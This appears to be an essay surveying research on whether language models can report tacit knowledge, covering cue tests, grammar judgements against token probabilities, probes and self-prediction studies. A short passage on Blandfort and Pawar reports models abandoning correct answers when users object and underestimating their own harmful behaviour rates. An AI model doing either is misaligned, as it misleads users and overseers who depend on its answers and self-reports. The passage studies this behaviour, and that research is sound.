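People can also explain their behaviour confidently and be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

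In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even when questioned persistently. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

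Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by judging which causes seem plausible, not by observing their own thinking. If so, an outsider should give the same explanations. They tested this with an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, leaving out a description of a messy crib for some readers. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen it predicted nearly the same effect that the others wrongly reported.

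A language model has learned from many explanations of this kind, so it may well also give plausible causes instead of real ones. Nisbett and Wilson's account also implies that a correct explanation is not good evidence of access to the cause, because people will be right whenever the real cause is the plausible one. A test of a model should therefore include rules that an outsider would not guess, and compare the model's answers with an outsider's.

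The account remains disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, and that people who fail it may still be able to observe the process of deciding. This distinction matters when researchers question models. To answer "Why did you prefer this sentence?" correctly, a model has to know what inside it caused the preference. It can answer "What rule do these sentences follow?", which is about English, from examples without knowing anything about itself.

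### Available and accessible

Research on memory offers a cleaner way to show that someone has knowledge they did not produce. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called information available if a person has stored it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of a test.

In one experiment, 929 high-school students heard lists of words grouped under category names, such as "weapons—bomb, cannon" and "professions—engineer, lawyer". They had to remember the words but not the category names. Half then wrote down the words they could recall on blank numbered lines, and the other half received the category names as cues.

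The cues helped most with a list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students with cues recalled 19.8 more words on average, an increase of 126%. Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, without knowing what the test would be, so they must have stored similar amounts. The students without cues must therefore have stored many words that they could not access.

A student who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing could contribute. On one 24-word list, the cued group wrote down 3.1 more words per person than the uncued group, including wrong ones. Based on norms for how often people name each word when given its category, lucky guesses would account for about 0.16 of a correct word per person. The actual difference in correct words was more than ten times that.

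Tulving and Pearlstone explain why a recognition test would not have been enough to show that a word was available in memory. The experimenter supplies the whole word, and the person only has to decide whether it was on the list. The person might have stored enough to make that decision but not enough to produce the word. Producing the word in response to a cue is better evidence that it was available.

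The same applies to asking a model to choose a rule from a list. Cues for rules are harder to design than cues for words. The category "weapons" leaves many possible words, but a hint that a comma depends on the length of the subject reveals most of the rule. A wrong hint of the same form helps control for this. If the model states a rule just as confidently after the wrong hint "it depends on the tense of the verb" as after the correct hint "it depends on the length of the subject", it is probably building the rule from the hint.

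### Words that models cannot find

Xia, Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to language models in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026). They gave six models definitions and asked for the matching words, using 1,503 items in English and 903 in Chinese. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models from 2024, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

Each model had 21 attempts at each word. In one, it always took the most probable next token, and in the other 20 it sampled from its probabilities. A word counted as a failure only if none of the attempts produced an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the words in the Chinese set, which was designed to be harder.

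The models could usually recognise the words they had failed to produce. Xia and colleagues offered them four options in different orders, and for every missed word the models failed to recognise, they recognised 11.2 in English and 4.9 in Chinese. But a model can pass such a test by working out which option fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong word that partly fitted, the models chose that word 28% to 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

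For the main test, the researchers therefore removed the options and gave the model the missing word's first letter in English, or its first character in Chinese, as a cue. They then sampled 20 new answers. Some words would have appeared in 20 more attempts even without the cue. A word with a 10% chance on each attempt, for example, has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of never appearing in 20. So the researchers also ran a matched retry with the same prompt and number of attempts but no cue.

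| What the model received | English words recovered | Chinese words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

With the correct cue, the models recovered more of the failed words than they did on the retry, by 50.3 percentage points in English and 29.8 in Chinese. Every model showed this gain in both languages. In one of the clearest cases, the largest Qwen model had to name the belief that countries should conduct their international relations independently. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It never gave that answer on the retry or after a wrong letter.

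Three people examined the English failures by hand to check whether the first letter helped only by ruling out other acceptable answers. A majority agreed that 330 of the failures had a single right answer, and on those the gain from the first letter was still 50.5 points.

The models may have retrieved the word, or they may have searched for one that fitted both the definition and the letter. Either process would explain why a wrong letter makes the models do worse, and why they almost never produced invented words when given those words' first letters, since the prompt asked for real words. In English, the models reached the right word 28.9 points more often than a wrong word that fitted the definition equally well. This is some evidence for retrieval, but it comes from 44 items, and the Chinese comparison found no difference. Xia and colleagues leave the question open. In either case the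 model must have stored the word, because a first letter and a definition do not contain the rest of it.

The models also recovered words when told to think step by step without a cue. In a smaller comparison with five attempts each, this instruction added 31.1 points over a retry in English and 5.8 in Chinese. In English, hints, options and reasoning all helped, and a wrong hint did not. This is close to the pattern in the table expected for knowledge that the request does not call up.

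Results for words may not hold for rules. In the comparison Xia and colleagues report, the same cue test recovered 63% of the failures on English words but only 2.0% of those on 300 facts that were not about vocabulary. A rule of grammar has no first letter to give as a cue, and the model may not have stored the rule in any form that resembles a sentence.

Xia and colleagues also tested whether models can tell when a word is available. Models could reply that the word was on the tip of their tongue, meaning that they felt they knew it but could not retrieve it. After a failed attempt, they gave this reply about as often for words they could not recognise as for words they could. Across fourteen models in a wider comparison on the English items, the number of these replies ranged from 4 to 1,468, while the number of words a model failed to produce but could recognise varied by no more than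 a factor of four. The replies seem to reflect each model family's habits more than what the model knows.

Models' confidence ratings from 0 to 100 predicted whether they would find the word no better than chance. The probability a model gave to the token "Yes", when asked whether it would be able to recognise the word, did predict this better than chance. So researchers who want to apply the guessing or zero-correlation criterion to models should probably not rely only on the models' stated confidence. The probabilities are more promising, although they did not reliably separate words a model could recognise from words it could not.

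### The Ancient Greek exercise

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan came across a failure of access while learning Ancient Greek. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from an early chapter of his textbook. The model made mistakes that he could spot after a week of study, but it could correct them if he prodded it in the right direction. He challenged people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer from the model without his help. They could give it every Ancient Greek textbook but could not tell it the answer. He later offered a prize of $100 and a textbook.

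The mistakes were in the accents, which change according to the neighbouring words. A word with an acute accent on its last vowel normally changes it to a grave when another word follows. "Greek" is Ἑλληνικός on its own, but "Greek word" is Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος. Before ἐστιν, "is", νῆσος gains a second accent, giving νῆσός ἐστιν, "it is an island". But λόγος has an acute on its second-to-last vowel and cannot take another on the last, so the verb takes the accent instead, giving λόγος ἐστίν, "it is a word". Someone who copies νῆσος unchanged from a word list into a blank before ἐστιν gets the accents wrong.

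Opus 4.6 changed some of the accents correctly but not all of them. Filan's best evidence that it knew the rules was that it got all the accents right when he translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back, though it made a different mistake with the form of the word for "not". Both tasks required the model to use the rules. Filan did not ask it to state them, but he thought it could probably have taught them to someone who asked for an introductory course.

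One objection was that the test was unfair, because filling in a blank naturally means inserting the given word unchanged. If the model read the exercise that way, its answers would not show whether it could access its knowledge of the accent rules. Filan replied that other exercises in the book require students to change the forms of words. Opus 4.6 also changed some accents, so it was not consistently inserting words unchanged. It almost always changed ἀλλά, "but", to ἀλλὰ, perhaps because another word nearly always follows it in real text. If so, this suggests that the model was partly relying on familiar forms during the exercise, even though it could apply the rules more widely when translating.

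Filan received just over twenty submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. People typically told the model to check its work, or generated many answers and had it choose the best. Filan thought these attempts did worse on average than giving it the plain exercise with extended reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent about $100 on a system in which several copies of the model worked on the exercise and reviewed the results, but it also failed. The model rarely identified accents as something to check. One participant who already knew the answer did eventually get a correct run by stressing how much room the model had to think and how strict the marker would be.

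Filan suggested translating the completed passage into English and back, then using the result to fill in the blanks. He believed nobody had tried this. It might well have worked, but someone who didn't know what was wrong would have had little reason to choose it.

Opus 4.7 came out just over a week after the challenge began. It failed when Filan first tried it, but he had not correctly turned on the setting that lets it reason before answering. With that setting on, it solved the exercise at once. Filan guessed that it was generally more capable, or that its new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, made accents easier to handle.

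A reader compared how the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 tokenizers split several Greek phrases. Both split the Greek words in essentially the same way, including pairs that differed only in an accent, so cleaner handling of accents is unlikely to explain the improvement. The one clear difference was that Opus 4.7 treated the blank as a single token, while Opus 4.6 split it in two. The check does not establish what caused the improvement.

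Opus 4.6's behaviour fits "not called up" fairly well, since a specific hint about the accents helped and general instructions to be careful did not. But Filan suspected that the exercise had put the model in the role of an English speaker learning Ancient Greek, who would find these rules difficult. In that case its mistakes would have been human-imitating answers. He did not know how to test this, but one could present the same incomplete sentences as a damaged inscription to restore, without mentioning students or textbooks, and see whether the accents improve.

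The exercise shows that a model can fail to use even documented knowledge when a task doesn't prompt for it in the right way. It doesn't show that a model knows something nobody has written down, because textbooks explain these accent rules. Filan noticed the failure because he had learned the rules himself. If they had been undocumented, he would not have known to ask about the accents.

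## Comparing a model's predictions with its answers about grammar

Filan could check Claude's Greek only against what he had learned himself. When researchers can see a model's token probabilities, they can also check its answers about grammar against its predictions. They compare the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair, then ask the model which sentence is better. If the model usually gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability but often picks the wrong one when asked, it may have tacit knowledge of the grammar, although a confusing question would produce the same result.

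### Scoring the answers

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, put both results on the same kind of scale. For two sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct measure is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

which is positive if the model gives S₁ the higher probability. For the asked judgement, a prompt lists the sentences as 1 and 2, asks which is the better English sentence, and ends with "My answer is". The researchers then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. A model may lean towards "1" whatever the sentences are, so they ask twice, with S₁ first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and take the average:

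ΔAsked = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))].

In an invented example, S₁ is the grammatical sentence. When it comes first, the model gives "1" a probability of 80% and "2" 20%. When it comes second, the model gives "1" 60% and "2" 40%, so the more probable answer is wrong. The differences in log probability between the correct and incorrect answers are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and their average is 0.49. Averaging cancels the model's bias towards "1", and the positive result shows that the model favours S₁.

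Song and colleagues used eight wordings of the question. In five, they asked the model to choose between the two sentences. In the other three, they asked about each sentence separately, for example whether it was acceptable in English, and subtracted one result from the other.

### Poor grammar or a hard question

Hu and Levy began this line of work in 2023, in response to researchers who had tested models' grammar by asking the models about it. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues had GPT-3 judge sentences with rare constructions and concluded that it failed to understand even common words. Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT to compare two English sentences and argued that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy objected that such questions test both whether a model has the relevant grammar and whether it can report the result of applying that grammar to a sentence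 quoted in a prompt.

Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between two possible last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judged sentences one at a time, and compared the two sentences of a minimal pair. The last two tasks used 735 pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each task, they compared the direct measure with three ways of wording the question.

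The direct measure nearly always gave the best results. The answers matched the probabilities less closely as the task and wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Models that did better than chance on single sentences improved when they saw both sentences of a pair. Both tasks required the same grammar, so the difference must have come from the form of the question.

If Katzir is right, this explanation is unlikely. People can often correct a grammatical slip if they have more time, so a slip need not show that they lack the rule. Katzir argues that extra time doesn't help a language model, and that its behaviour directly reflects what it knows. Hu and Levy reply that the knowledge in a model's sentence probabilities can differ from how it answers a question. They add that models sometimes correct their errors after seeing a few examples or writing out their reasoning.

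Others, including Dentella, have argued that researchers should test models and people by the same method. Linguists ask people for judgements, but they can assume that an adult understands the question. They could not assume this of the models in Hu and Levy's experiments. A poor answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the grammar, although it shows that the model could not use the grammar to answer that question.

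### Agreement in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison beyond English. Their test set, MultiBLiMP, contains 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages, all of which test agreement, as in "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". They tested base and post-trained models from six families. When they asked the models for a judgement, they told them to answer only 1 or 2, and they turned off written reasoning in models that offer it.

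They define the inarticulate gap as a post-trained model's accuracy on the direct measure minus the accuracy of the judgements it gives when asked. The table shows results for the largest model in each family, with every language weighted equally. Scores are percentages, and gaps are percentage-point differences between the unrounded scores.

| Model | Base, direct | Base, asked | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, asked | Inarticulate gap |
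|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |
| Average | 81.9 | 70.1 | 78.3 | 69.6 | 8.7 |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-trained models retain grammatical knowledge they cannot articulate. In the clearest case, Llama 3 8B scores 79.2% when judged by its probabilities but only 57.3% when judged by its answers, where guessing would score 50%.

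The form of the question may account for some of this gap. Chen and Jumelet showed each pair in only one order, chosen by whether the grammatical sentence had an odd or even number of characters. This balances the positions across the test but does not cancel a model's bias towards answering "1" within a pair. The model in the invented example would get about half of such pairs wrong, although averaging over both orders would show the right preference every time.

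The gap also depends on a model's size and on how much text exists in a language. In the seven languages with the most web text, the gap for Gemma 3 shrank from 22.8 points in the smallest model to 3.8 in the largest. In the 36 languages with the least text, it was small at every size, from 3.5 points in the smallest model to 4.7 in the largest. The direct measure was close to chance in many of these languages, so there was little knowledge for the answers to reflect. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model's answers reflect its knowledge well or that the model has little knowledge of the language.

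### When the answers beat the probabilities

For Gemma 4 31B the gap reverses, because its score on the direct measure fell by 9.5 points after post-training. Its answers also became slightly less accurate, falling from 84.4% to 82.3%, so the reversal doesn't show that post-training taught the model to express its knowledge.

The post-trained Gemma 4's answers contain correct information that its probabilities lack. With every language weighted equally, the model must answer correctly on at least 6% of pairs where its probabilities favour the wrong sentence. This conflicts with a claim of hidden knowledge, which treats the probabilities as a record of what the model knows and the answers as an incomplete report of it.

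The drop in the direct score probably does not mean that the model forgot much grammar. Post-training turned 14.5% of the pairs from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right. The base model's preference had often been weaker on the pairs that turned wrong. In one of them, the post-trained model preferred "remains" to "remain" in "Many details remain to be worked out". A model of this size very likely still knows that "details" takes a plural verb.

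Chen and Jumelet also scored post-trained models on sentences in a chat format, where a sentence without a question is unusual. When they added an English line naming the sentence's language, Gemma 4's direct score rose from 76.1% to 79.8%. If we instead compare Gemma 4's answers after post-training with the base model's probabilities, the answers score about 3 points lower, so the gap is positive again.

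The reversal shows that the size and even the sign of the gap depend on which probabilities researchers use, but it does not refute the claim that Llama 3 has hidden knowledge. The gap is also a net figure, so a gap of zero could mean that the answers and probabilities agree on every pair, or that they disagree on many pairs but are right equally often.

### Whether probability is a fair measure

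Even a base model's probabilities are an imperfect measure of its grammatical knowledge because, as Hu and colleagues pointed out, they also reflect how likely the message is. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether base models represent grammaticality separately from probability. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a probe to distinguish the originals from the copies using the model's activations at the end of each sentence, and tested the probe on collections of sentences that linguists had designed to cover specific kinds of error.

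Across six base models, the probes scored the acceptable sentence higher in 80% to 88% of the English minimal pairs in BLiMP, a standard collection. Average log probability per token was higher for the acceptable sentence in 75% to 80% of pairs. The probes' advantage was larger on unpaired sentences. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for probability. But probability was more accurate for some constructions, including reflexives such as "The cats licked themselves".

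The probes were less accurate than probability for identifying which of two grammatical sentences described a more plausible event, such as "The actor won the award" rather than "The actor won the battle". Their scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the test. These results suggest that the probes measure something closer to grammar than to general likelihood. The probes were also more accurate than the same models' answers to questions about grammaticality, even when the prompt included worked examples.

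A probe might instead have learned some peculiarity of its training sentences. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reduced this risk by using a simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence by whether its activation falls above or below a threshold along that direction.

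Li and Kim compared these probes with others fitted to shuffled labels. They also found that differences in plausibility, factual truth and similar properties could not fully explain the results. The probes also worked on kinds of error they had not been fitted to and, to some degree, on other languages. As a control, Li and Kim fitted probes at the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical. These did about as well as probes fitted to shuffled labels, as expected if the original probes detect the error itself.

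Probability therefore seems to be a reasonable but incomplete measure of a base model's grammar. If researchers counted what a probe can find as part of a model's knowledge, the model's answers would often seem to fall further short of what it knows. But a probe learns from a researcher's labels, and the model may not use what the probe finds. Wang and colleagues left out post-trained models because post-training changes their probabilities in task-specific ways. That explanation fits what happened to Gemma 4.

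### How often the two measures agree

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's answers and predictions come from the same knowledge. Song and colleagues studied this in 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 English minimal pairs. Of these, 670 came from BLiMP, ten for each type of construction, and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* that differed by only one word.

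All the models did better than chance on both measures. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate on the direct measure than when asked, while larger ones were more accurate when asked. Song and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models understand the questions better.

Agreement between the two measures was low. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

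κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two measures had a kappa of around 0.25. If each measure were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about 81%, and each measure would be right on nearly two-thirds of the pairs that the other got wrong.

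When a model's answers are more accurate than its probabilities, they cannot just be a noisy report of those probabilities, because noise would add errors instead of correcting them. A large model may answer from what it has read in grammars and linguistics papers. It may also draw on an internal signal like the one that probes detect, which depends less on how common a sentence is than the probabilities do. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's answers about grammar reflect real knowledge, but not the same knowledge that determines its probabilities.

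### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model could have some access to its own probabilities even if its answers also draw on other sources. Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged self-access, meaning that a model can report on itself better than an equally informed outsider could.

For every combination of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, the researchers calculated how closely A's answers tracked B's probabilities across the sentence pairs. If A has privileged self-access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than another model's.

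A could also match itself better because A and B learned from different texts and so have different habits. A's answers may then reflect its own habits without any access to its probabilities. The best comparison is therefore with a near-twin, such as another version of OLMo 2 that has the same size and learned from the same data in a different order. The probabilities of these versions are very similar, so any other model could hardly predict A better than its twin does.

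The main grammar test used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model gets right reveal little. The researchers also ran a simpler test in which the models chose between two possible last words for a text. Some of these texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words. These have no right answer, so a model's answers and predictions cannot match merely because both are correct.

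The table gives the results for the OLMo 2 models. The middle column is the average correlation between a model's answers and the probabilities of other OLMo 2 models. The last column is how much the correlation changes when the model's own probabilities are used instead.

| Test | Correlation with other OLMo 2 models | Change for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| 294 disputed grammar pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
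| All grammar pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Last words, Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| Last words, news | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Last words, nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Last words, random strings | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Across all 21 models, answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, so the answers carried some information about the probabilities. But once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. The result was the same for the largest models alone.

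The test would probably miss a model's access to its own probabilities if that access were weak. Near-twins have such similar probabilities that even a model with good access to its own could do only slightly better than its twin. But the answers of a model with good access should have tracked its own probabilities closely, and on the disputed pairs the correlation never exceeded 0.25. The results are therefore strong evidence against accurate access under these conditions, but only weak evidence against partial access. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, and the newest date from 2024.

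### Models trained to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* reached a more positive conclusion from a different kind of test. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character or whether the next number in a sequence would be even. They then trained GPT-4o to predict the same properties, using the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

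The researchers took a model trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no questions about itself. Its predictions followed the new behaviour instead of the old. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself in the first round of training. But the approach failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

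Song and colleagues point out that Llama and GPT-4o differ too much in training data and design to count as near-twins, so Llama may have learned to predict its own behaviour more easily without having special access to it. The models in *Looking Inward* also needed fine-tuning before they did well, whereas Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them. Both studies could be right if fine-tuning can create a form of self-access that models otherwise lack. To test this, researchers could train two near-twins to report one model's sentence preferences and see whether that model does better than the other.

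In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add that the self-predictions in *Looking Inward* are consistent with simulation. The model might work out internally what it would answer, then report the second character of that answer. This would apply its ordinary abilities to an imagined question and require no representation of its own states. Reliable simulation could still help a model find a tacit rule by giving it examples of its own usage to study.

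### Reports that need no look inside

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model's report to depend on internal information that is not available from the input alone, and to come from a representation of the model's own states. They re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection.

In the first, a model sees sentences with labels derived from its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict these labels as well as the model could, using only the vectors that represent the input words before the model processes them. When they scrambled the labels used to derive the task, so that the resulting labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer.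 The model's earlier success therefore didn't require access to its activations.

In the second experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models still failed to tell the two cases apart when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

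These results show how easily a task that seems to require introspection can have another solution. Questions about grammar are especially prone to this problem because the prompt contains the whole sentence. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show that models cannot introspect.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a similar problem when models describe their own behaviour. They measured how 12 models from six developers behaved on nine tests, including one of how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their actual behaviour (0.04 on average).

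When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. It was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 for the average of the other models' predictions about themselves. The answers seem to have come from a general picture of AI assistants. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models also gave lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

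The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the result is not due to testing only old or small models. The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training.

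None of these tests concerned grammar, but the comparison with AI agents in general would suit it well. Researchers could ask a model which adjective order it follows and, separately, which order English speakers follow. If both answers predicted the model's probabilities equally well, the first would be no evidence that the model had used any information about itself.

### From one sentence to a rule

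Blandfort and Pawar suggest why self-prediction might work for a single response but not for general behaviour. When a model processes a prompt, its activations may contain the answer it is about to give, and it can be trained to report a property of that answer. But its activations for one prompt need not represent how it behaves across hundreds of prompts, a tendency that may exist only in its parameters.

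Judging a sentence and stating a rule may differ in the same way. When a model processes "She kicked the red big ball", its activations may contain a signal that something is wrong, which it can use to answer a question about the sentence. That signal need not identify the broken rule. Wang and colleagues' probes learned only from randomly damaged sentences, but they also detected errors of agreement and other specific constructions. Conversely, probes trained on BLiMP's specific errors recognised randomly damaged sentences almost perfectly. A model that relied on such a general signal would resemble the person Stich describes, who labels sentences correctly but cannot say what led to the judgement.

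To state the rule that size comes before colour, a model has to know what "red big ball" has in common with "blue small car", and how both differ from "big red ball". It doesn't need to know this to answer a question about a single sentence or pair, so it could answer every such question about adjective order correctly and still give the wrong rule, or none, when asked for it.

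## Asking for the rule itself and checking the answer

To find out whether a model can state a rule, researchers have to ask for it and check the answer. How convincing the answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct, as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment showed.

### What a stated rule has to do

A stated rule should predict the model's choices, even where they differ from normal English. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model prefers the usual order in 90 of 100 new adjective pairs. The rule "size before colour" predicts the usual order every time, so it matches the model on 90 pairs. "Shorter word first" matches on 94, because it also predicts the model's mistakes, such as preferring "red enormous ball" to "enormous red ball". The second rule describes the model better, although it describes English worse. Both rules predict "big blue", so researchers need to test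 pairs like "enormous" and "red", where the rules disagree.

Researchers should also use undocumented rules, or rules they invented for the test, so that the model can't have copied the rule from text about language.

Finally, someone who doesn't already know the rule should be able to use it, as newcomers did when they followed other people's instructions in Robert Mathews's experiment with letter strings. This is harder to test in English, because English speakers can ignore the instructions and choose what sounds right. They would score very well with the instruction "Put the adjectives in the order that sounds natural", even though it contains no information about adjective order. To prevent this, researchers could replace the adjectives with invented words labelled "size" or "colour", and compare readers given the model's rule with readers given a wrong rule or none.

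A rule that passes all these checks is accurate, and the model can state it. Showing that the model has privileged self-access would require a further comparison, such as the near-twin test.

### Simple rules about strings of words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested models on rules that fit in one sentence, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Their collection, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule. In one task, a model sees strings of five words or digits, each labelled True or False according to the rule, and has to label a new string. In another, it sees similar labelled strings and has to state the rule. They finished most of the work by June 2023.

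Ordinary strings don't fully determine the rule. A model that has seen only lower-case text can't tell whether "contains the word 'dog'" covers "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered strings in 15 ways, such as misspelling the key word ("recieve"), putting a space inside it ("fro g"), or replacing it with a related word ("shrub" for "bush") or a translation ("gato" for "cat"). They point out that even these cases can't rule out every alternative. A model might be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appears. This is Quine's problem again, so they accepted rules that closely predict the model's labels on a wide range of strings.

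In the main comparison, each prompt contained 64 labelled examples, half of them altered. For each model, the table shows average accuracy in per cent on the three kinds of rule it applied best to ordinary strings. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller relatives of GPT-3. Guessing would score about 0% in the last column and 50% in the others.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule |
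|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 labelled the strings almost as well as GPT-4 but stated the rule only 7% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4. It also could not recognise the rule when given two options. These figures overstate every model's ability because each was scored on the rules it did best on.

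The researchers then tried to make sure that GPT-3 had learned the rules. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, it labelled ordinary strings perfectly for ten kinds of rule. After further training on altered strings, it was more than 90% accurate on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. When asked to state the rules, it was wrong in all 200 cases, even though its prompt still contained 32 labelled examples. For each rule, the researchers also trained it to state the other nine and tested it on that one, but it still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and exceeded 15% on only one.

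The model seems to have followed rules it couldn't state, but its scores overstate how well it had learned them. When Sherburn and colleagues left one type of alteration out of the training, the model's accuracy on that type stayed above 90% for all ten rules if the alteration was misleading instructions, for six if it was extra spaces, and for only three if it was formatting marks. In some cases, the model had probably learned something narrower than the rule it was supposed to state.

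Of the five explanations for a failure to state a rule, "out of reach" fits the rules the model did learn, because 500 examples of stating rules brought little improvement. But those examples covered few kinds of rule, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not have tried hard enough.

### Finding a rule in examples on the page

GPT-4 could read the labelled strings while it answered, so it may have worked out the rule from them without using whatever process had produced its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

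*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes a direct way to check such answers. GPT-4 was shown sets of objects labelled according to a hidden rule, then asked to state the rule and label a new set. The researchers applied the stated rule to the new objects and compared the result with GPT-4's own labels. People in an earlier experiment did a similar task and also described their rules. Their descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying, so it would not be unusual for a model to leave out part of the rule it uses.

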